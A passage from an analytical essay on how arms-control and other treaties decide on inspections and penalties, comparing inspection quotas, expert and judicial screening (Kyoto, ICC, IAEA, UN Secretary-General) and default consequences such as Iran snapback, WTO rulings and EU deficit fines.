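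The two countries carried out 328 inspections between 2011 and March 2020, when the pandemic stopped them, close to their combined maximum of 36 a year. Members of the CWC, who have no limit on challenge inspections, have never requested one. The quota probably encouraged inspections because unused inspections expired at the end of the year and neither country had to make an accusation to request one.

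The quotas could not keep the agreements working, however, because a quota cannot help once a government stops admitting inspectors altogether. Podvig (2023) notes in *Menzingen Verification Experiment* that Russia's suspension ended New START's verification in practice.

### How a quota limits harassment

Suppose a country has 20 declared bases, and each inspection disrupts one of them for two days. A hostile neighbour that could inspect every week would cause 104 days of disruption a year. A quota of four inspections a year would limit the disruption to eight days.

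Harassment also reduces the neighbour's own chance of catching a violation. If one base hides a violation, four inspections of different bases chosen at random have a 20% chance of finding it. Each inspection the neighbour uses to harass a base it already knows to be clean lowers that chance by five percentage points, so it will find nothing if it uses all four that way. This discourages harassment without requiring a council to examine the neighbour's motives.

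Five hostile neighbours acting together could still make 20 inspections and cause 40 days of disruption. The host therefore needs a limit on how many inspections it must accept, say six a year, which would cut the disruption to 12 days. But once the neighbours have made all six, perhaps by March, the host can break the rules until the following January without risking another inspection. A friendly government could help the host cheat by using up some of the six on undemanding visits.

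The European agreements limited how many of a state's inspections could come from any one country. Under the Vienna Document, a state has to accept up to three area inspections a year, but no more than one from the same country. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe let a state refuse inspections from one country beyond half of its yearly quota for declared sites. These limits make it harder for one government to use up a state's quota, but several friendly governments could still do so between them.

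### Why accusations fit quotas badly

Checking a declared base produces useful information even when inspectors find no violation. They can compare their weapon count with the number the host reported, and a match gives some reason to trust the rest of the list. Podvig used the same approach in a trial at a former Swiss air defence site in March 2023, in which inspectors practised confirming that a storage site held no nuclear weapons. The imagined agreement in the trial covered a limited number of known sites, and its inspection procedures followed those of New START and the conventional forces treaty.

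Accusations usually concern undeclared sites, which the conventional forces treaty treated differently from declared ones. A member could request a challenge inspection of an undeclared area, but the host could refuse if it gave reasonable assurance that the area held none of the weapons the treaty limited. Governments that had accepted routine inspections without a right of refusal were unwilling to accept challenge inspections on the same terms.

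Suspicious events also occur at an uneven rate. A test ban might go ten years without a serious alarm and then have three in one summer. A quota of one inspection a year would go unused for ten years and be too small in the eleventh. If unused inspections carried over, they would be available in a crisis, but an abuser could also save them up.

Cost is another obstacle to guaranteeing each state an inspection. A visit to a declared unit takes a handful of people a day or two, while a search for a nuclear test may cost ten million dollars. At that price, if all 179 states that have ratified the CTBT (Namib Times, *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight*, 2026) used one guaranteed inspection a year, the bill would be about 1.8 billion dollars. That would never happen, but even a few pointless inspections a year would strain the organisation.

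The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has something like a quota, because no member has to accept two inspections at once. A state could face at most about six a year if each lasts the normal 60 days, or fewer than three if the Executive Council extends every inspection to 130 days. This limits the worst harassment without anyone having to prove abuse.

A treaty could also let each member request one inspection every five years without a vote, keeping the 30-vote rule for any others. An isolated government could then act on a serious suspicion, and would have a strong reason not to waste its only guaranteed inspection. The treaty would also have to limit how many of these inspections one state must accept, or a bloc of 20 rivals could take turns and send inspectors to the same country four times a year. A limit of one a year would prevent this, but a state planning a secret test could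 ask an ally to use up that year's inspection first. The council could still approve another inspection by vote, so the ally's request would not fully protect the state.

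## Giving the decision to experts, officials or judges

Some treaties leave the decision on an accusation to people who do not represent governments. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, a committee whose members serve as individuals decides whether a suspected breach deserves a hearing. At the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, judges decide whether the prosecutor may open certain investigations. The UN Secretary-General can order an investigation of an alleged chemical or biological attack without a vote. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, only partly fits this approach, because its inspectors raise the concern but governments vote on it.

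| | Kyoto Protocol | ICC | IAEA | UN Secretary-General's Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raises a concern | Expert review teams, or any member | The prosecutor | Inspectors, through the Director General | Any UN member |
| Test | Enough information, not trivial or ill-founded, based on the Protocol | A reasonable basis to proceed, within the court's jurisdiction | Has the state met its obligations, and can the agency rule out diversion? | Does the report justify an investigation? |
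| Deadline | Two or three weeks | None in the court's statute | None | None that binds |
| Who decides | A branch of ten elected individuals | Three judges | A board of 35 governments | The Secretary-General |

### Checking emissions accounts

The Kyoto Protocol's expert teams review each industrialised country's emissions accounts and tell the government about any problems they find. If the government doesn't fix a problem that involves a binding requirement, the team lists it as a "question of implementation" and the compliance committee takes it up. A government can also raise a question about its own compliance or, with supporting information, about another government's.

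The committee has two branches. The facilitative branch gives advice and early warnings. The enforcement branch deals with emission limits, reporting rules and eligibility for emissions trading, according to UNFCCC (2017), a paper from the UN's climate body. A branch first has three weeks, or two if eligibility for trading is at stake, to dismiss any question that lacks sufficient information, has no basis in the Protocol, or is "de minimis or ill-founded" (too small to matter or without merit). If the members cannot agree, a decision needs a three-quarters majority. In the enforcement branch, it also needs a majority of the members from industrialised countries and a majority of the rest.

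Greece was the first country to go through the whole enforcement procedure. A review team visited Athens in April 2007, while Greece was moving its emissions accounting from one institution to another. The team doubted that the new arrangements could produce reliable figures on time, and its report in late December raised a question of implementation. On 22 January 2008 the enforcement branch decided the question deserved a full examination. It heard Greece in early March and ruled on 17 April that Greece was in breach. Greece lost the right to trade emissions under the Protocol and had three months to submit a plan to repair its system. It got its trading rights back on 13 November, after another review.

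The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) covers two enforcement questions from that year. One concerned Canada, which had been late in setting up its registry of emission allowances. The committee's enforcement branch dropped the case once the registry was working. By the end of 2012 the branch had taken up questions about Greece, Canada, Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine, Lithuania and Slovakia. It sent all eight on to a full examination, so the preliminary check screened out none of them. The filtering happened earlier, when the review teams gave governments a chance to correct their accounts.

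The procedure worked much less well for an accusation made by governments. In 2006 South Africa, acting for the developing countries, complained that 15 industrialised countries had not submitted reports on their progress. The facilitative branch dropped the complaint against Latvia and Slovenia, but could not reach the three-quarters majority needed to pursue or drop the other 13 cases. Its members were supposed to be independent, but the high threshold still left them deadlocked over the simple question of whether a report had been submitted.

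A country that emitted more than its limit faced a heavier penalty than Greece did. It would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess, have to submit a plan for getting back within its limits, and lose the right to sell allowances. If a country with a limit of 500 million tonnes emitted 520 million, it would start the next period 26 million tonnes short. But under the Protocol, binding consequences require an amendment, which members never adopted, and the deduction has no effect on a country that takes on no further limit. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in December 2011 that it was leaving. Its withdrawal took effect a year later, before the committee could rule on its target.

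Kyoto's compliance committee was good at correcting bookkeeping errors. Experts could usually check the answers to its questions, and several of the countries it suspended had a financial reason to fix the problem quickly because they had surplus allowances to sell. Experts often can't check an accusation of secret nuclear testing, and the accused country has no similar financial reason to resolve it quickly.

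### Asking judges before the prosecutor proceeds

The ICC's prosecutor needs a panel of judges to authorise an investigation, unless a member state or the UN Security Council has referred the situation to the court. When governments negotiated the court's statute in Rome in 1998, many wanted a prosecutor who could act without a government's permission. The United States and others feared that such a prosecutor would pursue their soldiers and officials for political reasons. The judges' screen, which Argentina and Germany had proposed as a compromise, was a response to that fear.

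By the end of 2021 prosecutors had made seven requests of this kind. The judges refused only one, about Afghanistan. The dispute over that refusal shows how much a screen's results depend on what the people running it are allowed to consider.

The prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, asked in November 2017 to investigate alleged crimes by the Taliban, Afghan government forces, and American soldiers and intelligence officers. In April 2019 three judges found that the request met the legal requirements on evidence and jurisdiction, but refused it because they thought an investigation would not serve "the interests of justice". According to the appeal judgment recorded in ICC (2020), the judges had considered the gravity of the crimes and the victims' interests, and doubted that an investigation would be feasible and meaningful, partly because much time had passed and the governments concerned were unlikely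 to cooperate.

A week before the refusal, the United States had revoked Bensouda's visa. Critics suspected that the judges had given in to American pressure. No evidence has shown that they did. Whatever their motive, treating a lack of cooperation as a ground for refusing an investigation has a perverse effect, because a government can then protect its officials by promising not to cooperate.

In March 2020 the appeals judges unanimously reversed the decision. According to ASIL (2020), a summary from the American Society of International Law, they held that weighing the interests of justice was the prosecutor's job. The panel should have asked only whether there was a reasonable factual basis for an investigation and whether the potential cases appeared to fall within the court's jurisdiction. This made the screen much narrower, because judges could still reject a baseless investigation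 but could no longer reject one because they thought it wasn't worthwhile.

The correction was possible because the first panel had to give its reasons in writing. Its decision ran to 32 pages, according to the ICC's *Scheduling Order for the judgment on the appeal against the decision* (2020), and the prosecutor could identify the faulty step in its reasoning. An accuser who loses a vote in the test ban's council would have no written reasons to challenge and nobody to appeal to.

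Careful reasoning takes time, though. The first decision came almost 17 months after the request of 20 November 2017 (Kabul Press, *Afghanistan*, 2020), and the appeal took nearly 11 more. Afghanistan's government then asked the court to leave the matter to Afghan authorities. The prosecutor sought permission to resume in September 2021 and received it in October 2022 (ICC, 2023). A delay of almost five years may be tolerable when witnesses and documents survive, but the xenon that a nuclear inspection looks for would be gone within weeks.

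Judicial approval did not remove politics from the choice of targets. In September 2021 the new prosecutor, Karim Khan, said he would concentrate on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State and give the alleged American crimes lower priority. He cited limited resources, which may well have been true, but he did not need a judge's approval for the choice.

### From a nuclear inspector to a vote of governments

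IAEA inspectors routinely work inside a state's declared nuclear facilities, so they can find a problem without a government first making an accusation. A safeguards agreement obliges a state to declare its nuclear material and accept inspections. If inspectors conclude that a state is breaking its agreement, they report to the Director General, who informs the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member governments. The Board can call on the state to remedy the breach and must report a finding of non-compliance to the UN Security Council. Unlike the test ban's data centre, which may not judge compliance, the agency's staff can state that a government's explanation is not credible.

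The agency can also demand a special inspection when its ordinary access is not enough. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, counts only two attempts. The first was in 1992 in Romania, where the new government wanted the agency to check plutonium experiments from the communist period. The second was in February 1993, when the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April (IAEA 1993).

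The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* gives a higher count of about half a dozen special inspections in the 20 years before 1992. That count probably includes extra visits to declared sites, which are much less confrontational. Special inspections are rare on either count. Demanding one amounts to accusing the state of hiding something, and the Director General can expect the state to refuse, turning a technical question into a diplomatic crisis. The agency didn't demand one in Syria after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007, although outside experts urged it to.

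With Iran, the agency relied on years of questions and ordinary requests for access. Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. The Board passed five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024 calling on Iran to cooperate. On 31 May 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites.

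Twelve days later the Board adopted the resolution published as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It found that Iran's failure to cooperate was non-compliance, and separately that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. Neither finding required proof that Iran was building a bomb, and Grossi said the following week that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. An accuser would in practice have to prove more than this under the test ban. Under the safeguards agreement, a state can be found non-compliant simply for refusing to answer. That makes sense when the state has promised to account for all its nuclear material, but it would make less sense for tremors, because no government can account for every one on its territory.

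The vote was 19 to three, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). Most IAEA decisions need only a majority of the votes cast, so the abstentions did not count. The test ban's threshold of 30 votes out of 51 would correspond to 21 on a board of 35. At that level, three of the five Board resolutions on Iran listed here would have failed:

| Date | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained | 21 votes in favour? |
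|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Censured Iran for not cooperating | 20 | 2 | 12 | No |
| June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | No |
| November 2025 | Demanded cooperation and information on enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 | No |
| June 2026 | Regretted that Iran had not remedied the breach | 21 | 3 | 10 | Yes |
| September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Yes |

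The 2024 figures come from The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024), and those for November 2025 from the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). Governments might have voted differently under a stricter rule, and the Board's membership changes every year. But the 2025 finding, which followed six years of technical work and had hardly any open opponents, would still have fallen two votes short.

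Governments still voted with their allies even though inspectors had built the case. *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) lists the 19 governments that supported the resolution in June 2025, most of them Western states or American allies. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted no. But Colombia, Ecuador, Georgia and Morocco also voted yes, and a detailed report from a neutral staff probably made that easier for governments like these.

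On the day of the finding, Iran announced that it would build a new enrichment plant "in a secure location", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, as Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) notes, and the United States joined in. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Israel must have planned such a large operation well before the vote, so the finding can hardly have caused it. But Iranian officials blamed the agency for giving Israel a pretext, and inspectors lost access to the most important sites.

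The Board had left open when it would report to the Security Council, and it took another 15 months to do so, during which UN sanctions on Iran returned through a separate process. In June 2026 the Board complained, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's declared material for a year. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) says this material included 972 pounds (about 440 kilograms) of highly enriched uranium. Iran's ambassador called the September referral a "political tool" and said the continuing war made safe inspections impossible.

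The Security Council met on 27 October 2026, and Grossi again asked Iran for access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) contrasts this with 2006, when a similar referral led to a series of sanctions resolutions. The inspectors' evidence had a much larger effect in 2006 because the five permanent members were willing to act on it together.

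### Investigating an attack without a vote

In 1987 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports from any member state of chemical or biological weapons use, and the Security Council endorsed the arrangement in 1988. The Secretary-General decides whether a report justifies an investigation and chooses experts and laboratories from lists of government nominees. This fills a large gap for biological weapons, because the treaty banning them has no inspectors.

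The mechanism can clear up doubtful allegations as well as serious ones. Missions to Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 did not confirm the allegations that prompted them. Both missions cost far less than a large arms control inspection and did not require other governments to take sides beforehand.

Its best-known use was in Syria. On 20 March 2013 the Syrian government asked for an investigation of an attack the day before at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, which it blamed on rebels. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon announced one within a day. Britain and France then reported other suspected attacks, which they thought the government might have carried out. Ban wanted the team to investigate these too, but Syria refused to let it in on those terms.

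The inspectors reached Damascus on 18 August, 150 days after Ban's announcement. Three days later, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburb of Ghouta. The team was already in the city, so it could interview survivors and take samples within days. On 16 September it reported clear and convincing evidence of sarin. Its task was to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them.

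The power to start without a vote saved perhaps a few days in March, but the lack of a right of entry delayed the investigation by five months. A treaty designer who wants fast inspections has to secure access in advance, as the nuclear and chemical treaties do on paper. The mechanism also gives a great deal of discretion to one person, who can decline to investigate without having to win a public argument.

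### Moving the politics

The clearest gain from taking the decision away from governments is that judges and expert committees usually have to publish their reasons. An accuser can then correct a weak request, and outsiders can see whether similar cases get similar treatment. Governments on a council can treat similar cases differently without explaining why. In 2004 the IAEA's Board learned that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium in small experiments. It expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance, as it did Iran the following year. There were good reasons to treat the two differently, because Iran's programme was far larger and South Korea had cooperated. But the Board never set out a general rule that another government could rely on.

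Bloc voting probably also weakens when members sit as individuals, although the evidence is limited. Kyoto's enforcement branch ruled against six or seven European countries with European members taking part, but those rulings concerned accounting systems and did not affect national security. The deadlock over South Africa's complaint suggests that formal independence is less reliable when one group of countries accuses another.

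Governments that have no vote on a decision can still leave the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty weeks after the IAEA demanded a special inspection, Canada left Kyoto before it could face a ruling on its emissions, and Burundi and the Philippines left the ICC after its prosecutor began examining them. Each had other motives, and states also leave treaties whose members vote on everything. But a government that helped make a decision, or at least had a chance to defeat it, may find it harder to dismiss as foreign interference. Withdrawal would especially damage a test ban, because the monitoring stations on the departing state's territory might stop sending data.

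A government can also put pressure on a handful of officials more easily than on 30 other governments. In April 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General. It accused him of mismanagement, while he said that his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty had interfered with American plans for war. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions, and an international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. In 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on Fatou Bensouda, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the Afghanistan investigation. In 2025 it also sanctioned two of the appeals judges who had authorised that investigation.

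Ambition for another post can also expose officials to pressure. A photograph caption in the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (2026) names Grossi as one of four candidates for UN Secretary-General. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate, including the United States, which backed the resolutions against Iran, and Russia and China, which opposed them. Nothing shows that his candidacy affected his reports. A long, non-renewable term would reduce the temptation to please governments, and a ban on seeking another international post for a few years afterwards would reduce it further.

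Governments also keep control through appointments and money. They elect the ICC's judges and prosecutor, choose the IAEA's Director General, and fill the seats on Kyoto's committee. A state that cannot vote down an accusation can campaign for a more cautious official or oppose the budget that pays for investigations. These methods are slower and less precise than blocking a single inspection, and harder for the public to notice. Their slowness and imprecision are an advantage, because a government rarely knows years ahead which case it will want to stop.

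Some of the decision is political whoever makes it. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that "sufficient confidence" in compliance is a political standard, which depends on the stakes and on relations between the states. A panel of seismologists can estimate how likely it is that a signal came from an explosion, but it has no special knowledge of how much harm a missed test would do compared with a pointless search of another country's territory. If governments want such a panel to decide on inspections, they should agree on the required probability beforehand and write it into the panel's rules. Otherwise the experts will have to choose it themselves, probably without saying so.

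## Letting consequences follow unless someone stops them

Even after inspectors or judges have established the facts, governments usually still have to vote to impose a penalty. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, but Russia and China could have vetoed any new UN sanctions. Some agreements instead make the penalty the default and require a vote to stop it, much as the CWC does for challenge inspections. The existing arrangements closest to automatic enforcement are the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the dispute rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the European Union's budget rules.

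### Getting inspectors into a suspected site

The Iran deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Its eight participants were Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. If the IAEA suspected secret nuclear work at a site that Iran had not declared, the deal allowed 24 days to settle a dispute over access:

| Day | What must have happened |
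|---|---|
| 0 | The IAEA asks for access and gives its reasons in writing |
| 14 | Iran and the IAEA agree on access or on another way to resolve the concern |
| 21 | If they cannot agree, the participants' Joint Commission decides what Iran must do, by consensus or with at least five of eight votes |
| 24 | Iran carries out the decision |

The five-vote rule was an exception to the commission's rules, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), which normally require consensus. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, pointed out that the United States and the Europeans had five votes between them, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block access.

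The 24 days began only after the IAEA had told Iran what worried it and asked for an explanation, a step that had no deadline. Only the IAEA could start the procedure, so a government with secret intelligence had to convince the agency first, which gave some protection against invented evidence. INSS, an Israeli security institute, warned that the agency, Iran or the other powers could each derail the procedure.

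Critics also thought 24 days gave Iran time to remove evidence. Delay matters less for detecting uranium than for detecting a nuclear test, because uranium decays very slowly. But Iran could have removed computers or equipment for testing ordinary explosives without leaving any radioactive trace.

The voting rule had a weakness once the United States left the deal in May 2018, because the Europeans then had only four votes and the text still required five. The weakness was apparently never exploited, since there is no public record of the IAEA ever taking an access dispute to the commission.

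### Turning the veto around

If Iran had refused to carry out a decision on access, or had broken the deal in some other serious way, another participant could have brought back the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted. This procedure is known as snapback. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) sets out the steps:

1. A participant state notifies the council of something it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal.
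2. A council member submits a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the council's president must.
3. The council votes on the draft within 30 days of the complaint.
4. Unless the draft passes, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

Normally the accuser needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes to impose sanctions, and any permanent member can protect the accused with a veto. Under snapback, a complaint brought the sanctions back unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted, which also needed nine votes and could be vetoed. France could complain and then veto that resolution, restoring the sanctions even if the other 14 members wanted them to stay lifted. Russia could not use its veto to protect the accused, because vetoing the resolution would also have restored the sanctions. Germany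 could complain too, but it had no veto, so the sanctions would have returned only if a permanent member vetoed the resolution or fewer than nine members voted for it.

Russia and China both voted for this arrangement in 2015. The resolution says the deal sets no precedent for other states, which suggests that at least some governments did not want the idea copied.

Snapback had little screening of its own. The accuser only had to believe that Iran had broken the deal, and no neutral body had to agree. Talks came first, however. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows up to 30 days of discussion among officials and foreign ministers, with an optional opinion from an advisory board, then five days to consider that opinion. With the council's 30 days, a complaint would take about 65 days to bring back sanctions. The accuser could also stop the process by telling the council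 that the two sides had resolved the issue.

The severity of the penalty restrained accusers more than these steps did. Snapback restored all six resolutions at once, and Iran had already said it would treat this as grounds to stop honouring the deal. Snapback was therefore useless against a minor violation. Britain, France and Germany opened the dispute process in January 2020 and then extended the talks indefinitely. According to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website on the council's working methods, the three were widely reported to be trying to save the deal. They waited until 28 August 2025 to trigger snapback, 51 days before their right to do so would have expired.

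### Who counts as an accuser

The United States had tried to use snapback five years earlier, after it had left the deal. FDD (2020) argued for this in July of that year. Resolution 2231 names the United States among the "JCPOA participants" (JCPOA is the deal's official abbreviation). The American government argued in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that leaving a non-binding political deal could not change a right the resolution had given it.

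The United States filed its complaint that August. Thirteen of the council's 15 members objected that a state that had left the agreement was no longer a participant. The council's president, Indonesia's ambassador, declined to act, so nobody put a draft resolution to a vote. The United States concluded that the sanctions had returned by default in September, because the council had adopted no resolution to prevent it, but nearly every other government held that they had not returned because there was no valid complaint. The Biden administration withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

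The American reading had some support in the text, since the resolution has no provision for a named participant leaving. But it would have let a government abandon a bargain and still punish the other side for breaking it. The drafters could have prevented the dispute with one sentence limiting the right to states still participating when they complained.

The episode also shows that someone has to judge whether the conditions for an automatic penalty have been met. In 2020 the council's president did so by refusing to submit a draft, although the resolution gave the president no explicit power to reject a complaint.

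### The complaint that succeeded

Britain, France and Germany were still participants in 2025, which made their claim much stronger. They offered to delay snapback if Iran resumed full cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its stockpile of enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA on 9 September, but France's representative later told the council that Iran had still not been open about where its enriched uranium was.

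South Korea, which held the council's presidency, submitted the required draft on 8 September, according to Security Council Report (2025), a research organisation that follows the council. The council voted on 19 September. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes for the draft, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, with nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deadline by six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27 September.

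The draft fell five votes short, so no veto was needed. But the reversed default still decided the outcome. If the same nine governments had proposed new sanctions under the ordinary rules, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia and China would have vetoed the proposal.

Russia and China rejected the result. Russia called the three European governments "chronic violators" of the deal and said they had no legal or procedural basis for using snapback. China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal, which had deprived Iran of the promised economic benefits. According to a letter circulated that summer (United Nations, 2025), a complaint had to start with the deal's own dispute process. The Europeans replied that they had started that process in January 2020, as a report by the Secretary-General to the council notes (United Nations, 2025). Russia and China also hold that Resolution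 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions ended with it.

The resolution's wording favours the Europeans. It only "encourages" participants to use the deal's dispute process, and a notification is enough to start the 30 days. It also cancels the October expiry if the old sanctions have already returned, so the argument about expiry works only if snapback was invalid. The objection about the dispute process is the most serious, because the Europeans were relying on talks that they had left open for more than five years. Snapback did not depend on who broke the deal first, though China's complaint about the American withdrawal is reasonable as a matter of fairness.

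UN staff treat the sanctions as restored, and one official told the council in a briefing that they had applied again since 27 September. But no court has ruled on the dispute, and neither Russia nor China has changed its position.

### Sanctions without anyone to monitor them

The restored measures freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals with Iran and penalise work on its ballistic missiles. The European Union, Japan and Turkey reimposed restrictions within days. In June 2026 a group of Western and Gulf governments declared the sanctions binding on every UN member, as Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* reports. Russia and China do not recognise the sanctions. The American diplomat Tammy Bruce has accused Russia of breaking them by sending Iran attack helicopters in January 2026.

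Nobody can say confidently how widely governments apply the sanctions, because the bodies meant to monitor them barely function. Snapback formally restored a committee of council members and a panel of independent experts, but the council appoints the experts by consensus, so Russia and China could keep the panel empty by withholding agreement. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), they rejected the candidates proposed in April 2026 and opposed an American request to update the list of sanctioned people and companies.

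The quarrel also affected the council's other work. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reported that by August the council had not agreed on who would lead its committees that year. Western members could still win votes on procedural decisions, such as the agenda, because the veto does not apply to them. In March, the council voted 11 to two, with two abstentions, to hold a meeting on the Iran committee despite Russian objections.

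That majority could not renew the panel's mandate. On 17 September 2026 the council again split 11 to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, but this time the two opposing votes were vetoes. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that an American diplomat accused both countries of wanting to hide their own dealings with Iran. Russia's ambassador answered that the panel had no legal basis because snapback was illegal, though both explanations for the vetoes may be true.

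Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran specialist at FDD, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback by whether the United States and Europe could recreate the expert panel. They could not, and by October 2026 Washington was seeking a new multilateral monitoring body, Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*. One model is the team that a group of governments set up outside the Security Council after Russia ended UN monitoring of North Korea in 2024. Such a team can publish evidence, but governments that reject the sanctions have no reason to help it.

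Snapback may also have reduced inspectors' access. Iran responded by announcing that it would suspend its new agreement with the IAEA (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). Iran had already cut back cooperation after the Israeli and American attacks that June, so it is hard to know how much inspectors would have seen without snapback. The economic effect is just as hard to isolate, because the United States had restored its own, much broader sanctions in 2018.

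The drafters removed the veto from the decision to restore sanctions but left it in the decisions needed to carry them out. They could have let the panel's mandate continue until the council voted to end it, and let the Secretary-General's nominees take their posts unless the council rejected them. That would have kept independent reports coming, though it would not have made Russia or China obey the sanctions.

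### Trade rulings that take effect by default

The WTO applies a similar rule to far more cases. Before 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a panel of trade experts could hear a dispute, but its report became binding only if every member agreed, so the loser could block it. The European Community did so in 1993 and 1994, when panels found against its restrictions on banana imports.

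The WTO's founding agreements reversed this. A complaining government must first hold talks with the accused, usually for 60 days. If the talks fail, it gets a panel no later than the second meeting at which it requests one, unless all members present agree to refuse. Rejecting the panel's report requires the same unanimous agreement, including the winner's. If the loser does not comply, the winner can get permission to raise tariffs against it, again unless everyone objects. If the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators settle it.

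The banana dispute shows the difference this made. Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico and the United States brought a new case under the new rules and won in 1997, and the Europeans could not block the ruling. When they failed to comply, the United States got permission in 1999 to put tariffs on European goods worth up to 191 million dollars a year. Ecuador later got permission for about 202 million but never used it, probably because a small economy that taxes European imports mostly hurts itself. The two sides did not reach a final settlement until 2009.

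Trade penalties come after an independent finding, whereas snapback can follow an accusation alone. The order makes a large difference in the earlier worked example, where about 0.56 accusations a year passed the panel of seismologists but only 11% of them were true. If each one automatically led to a sanction, wrongful sanctions alone would do 15 units of harm a year (0.5 false accusations × 30 units each), compared with 2 from ignoring every alarm. If sanctions followed only when inspectors found evidence, the total harm would be about 1.8 units a year, including pointless inspections and missed violations.

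The WTO's procedure still required consensus among the WTO's members to appoint people to the Appellate Body. A losing party may appeal to this body, whose seven members hear cases in groups of three. The United States complained that the body was exceeding its powers and blocked new appointments. By December 2019, the body had too few members left to hear an appeal.

This gave losing governments a new way to stall, because governments may not adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. In November 2022 a panel ruled for the European Union against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. Indonesia appealed the following month to a body with no members, so the ruling could not be adopted. Governments, including the United States, have done this in more than two dozen cases. The EU, China, Japan and others have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators instead, but a government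 that has not joined can still stall a ruling by appealing to the empty body.

A losing government can now block a panel's report roughly as it could before 1995, though it has to file an appeal to do so. The drafters could have prevented this by making the report final if the Appellate Body did not rule in time.

### Fines that no one proposed

The European Union's budget rules limit government deficits to 3% of national income. Originally, finance ministers had to vote for each step towards a penalty, and in November 2003 they declined to take the next step against France and Germany. The EU changed this procedure after the euro crisis for countries that use the euro. Since December 2011, certain fines recommended by the European Commission, the EU's executive, are adopted automatically unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects them within ten days. A rejection requires the support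 of 55% of the voting countries, with 65% of their combined population.

The rule got its main test in 2016. On 12 July ministers agreed, by an ordinary vote, that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits. Each then faced a fine of up to 0.2% of national income, roughly two billion euros for Spain and 360 million for Portugal. The Commission recommended fines of zero, citing the difficult economic situation and the two countries' reforms. The timing also mattered, because Britain had voted to leave the EU a month earlier and few leaders wanted to punish two governments. The reversed vote then protected the lenient proposal, because ministers would have needed a qualified majority to overturn it.

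From 2011 to 2025 the EU did not fine any country for an excessive deficit. Spain and Austria paid much smaller fines for misreporting their figures, but those were approved by ordinary votes. In 2024 the EU cut the deficit fines to at most 0.05% of national income every six months, partly hoping that officials would be more willing to impose smaller fines.

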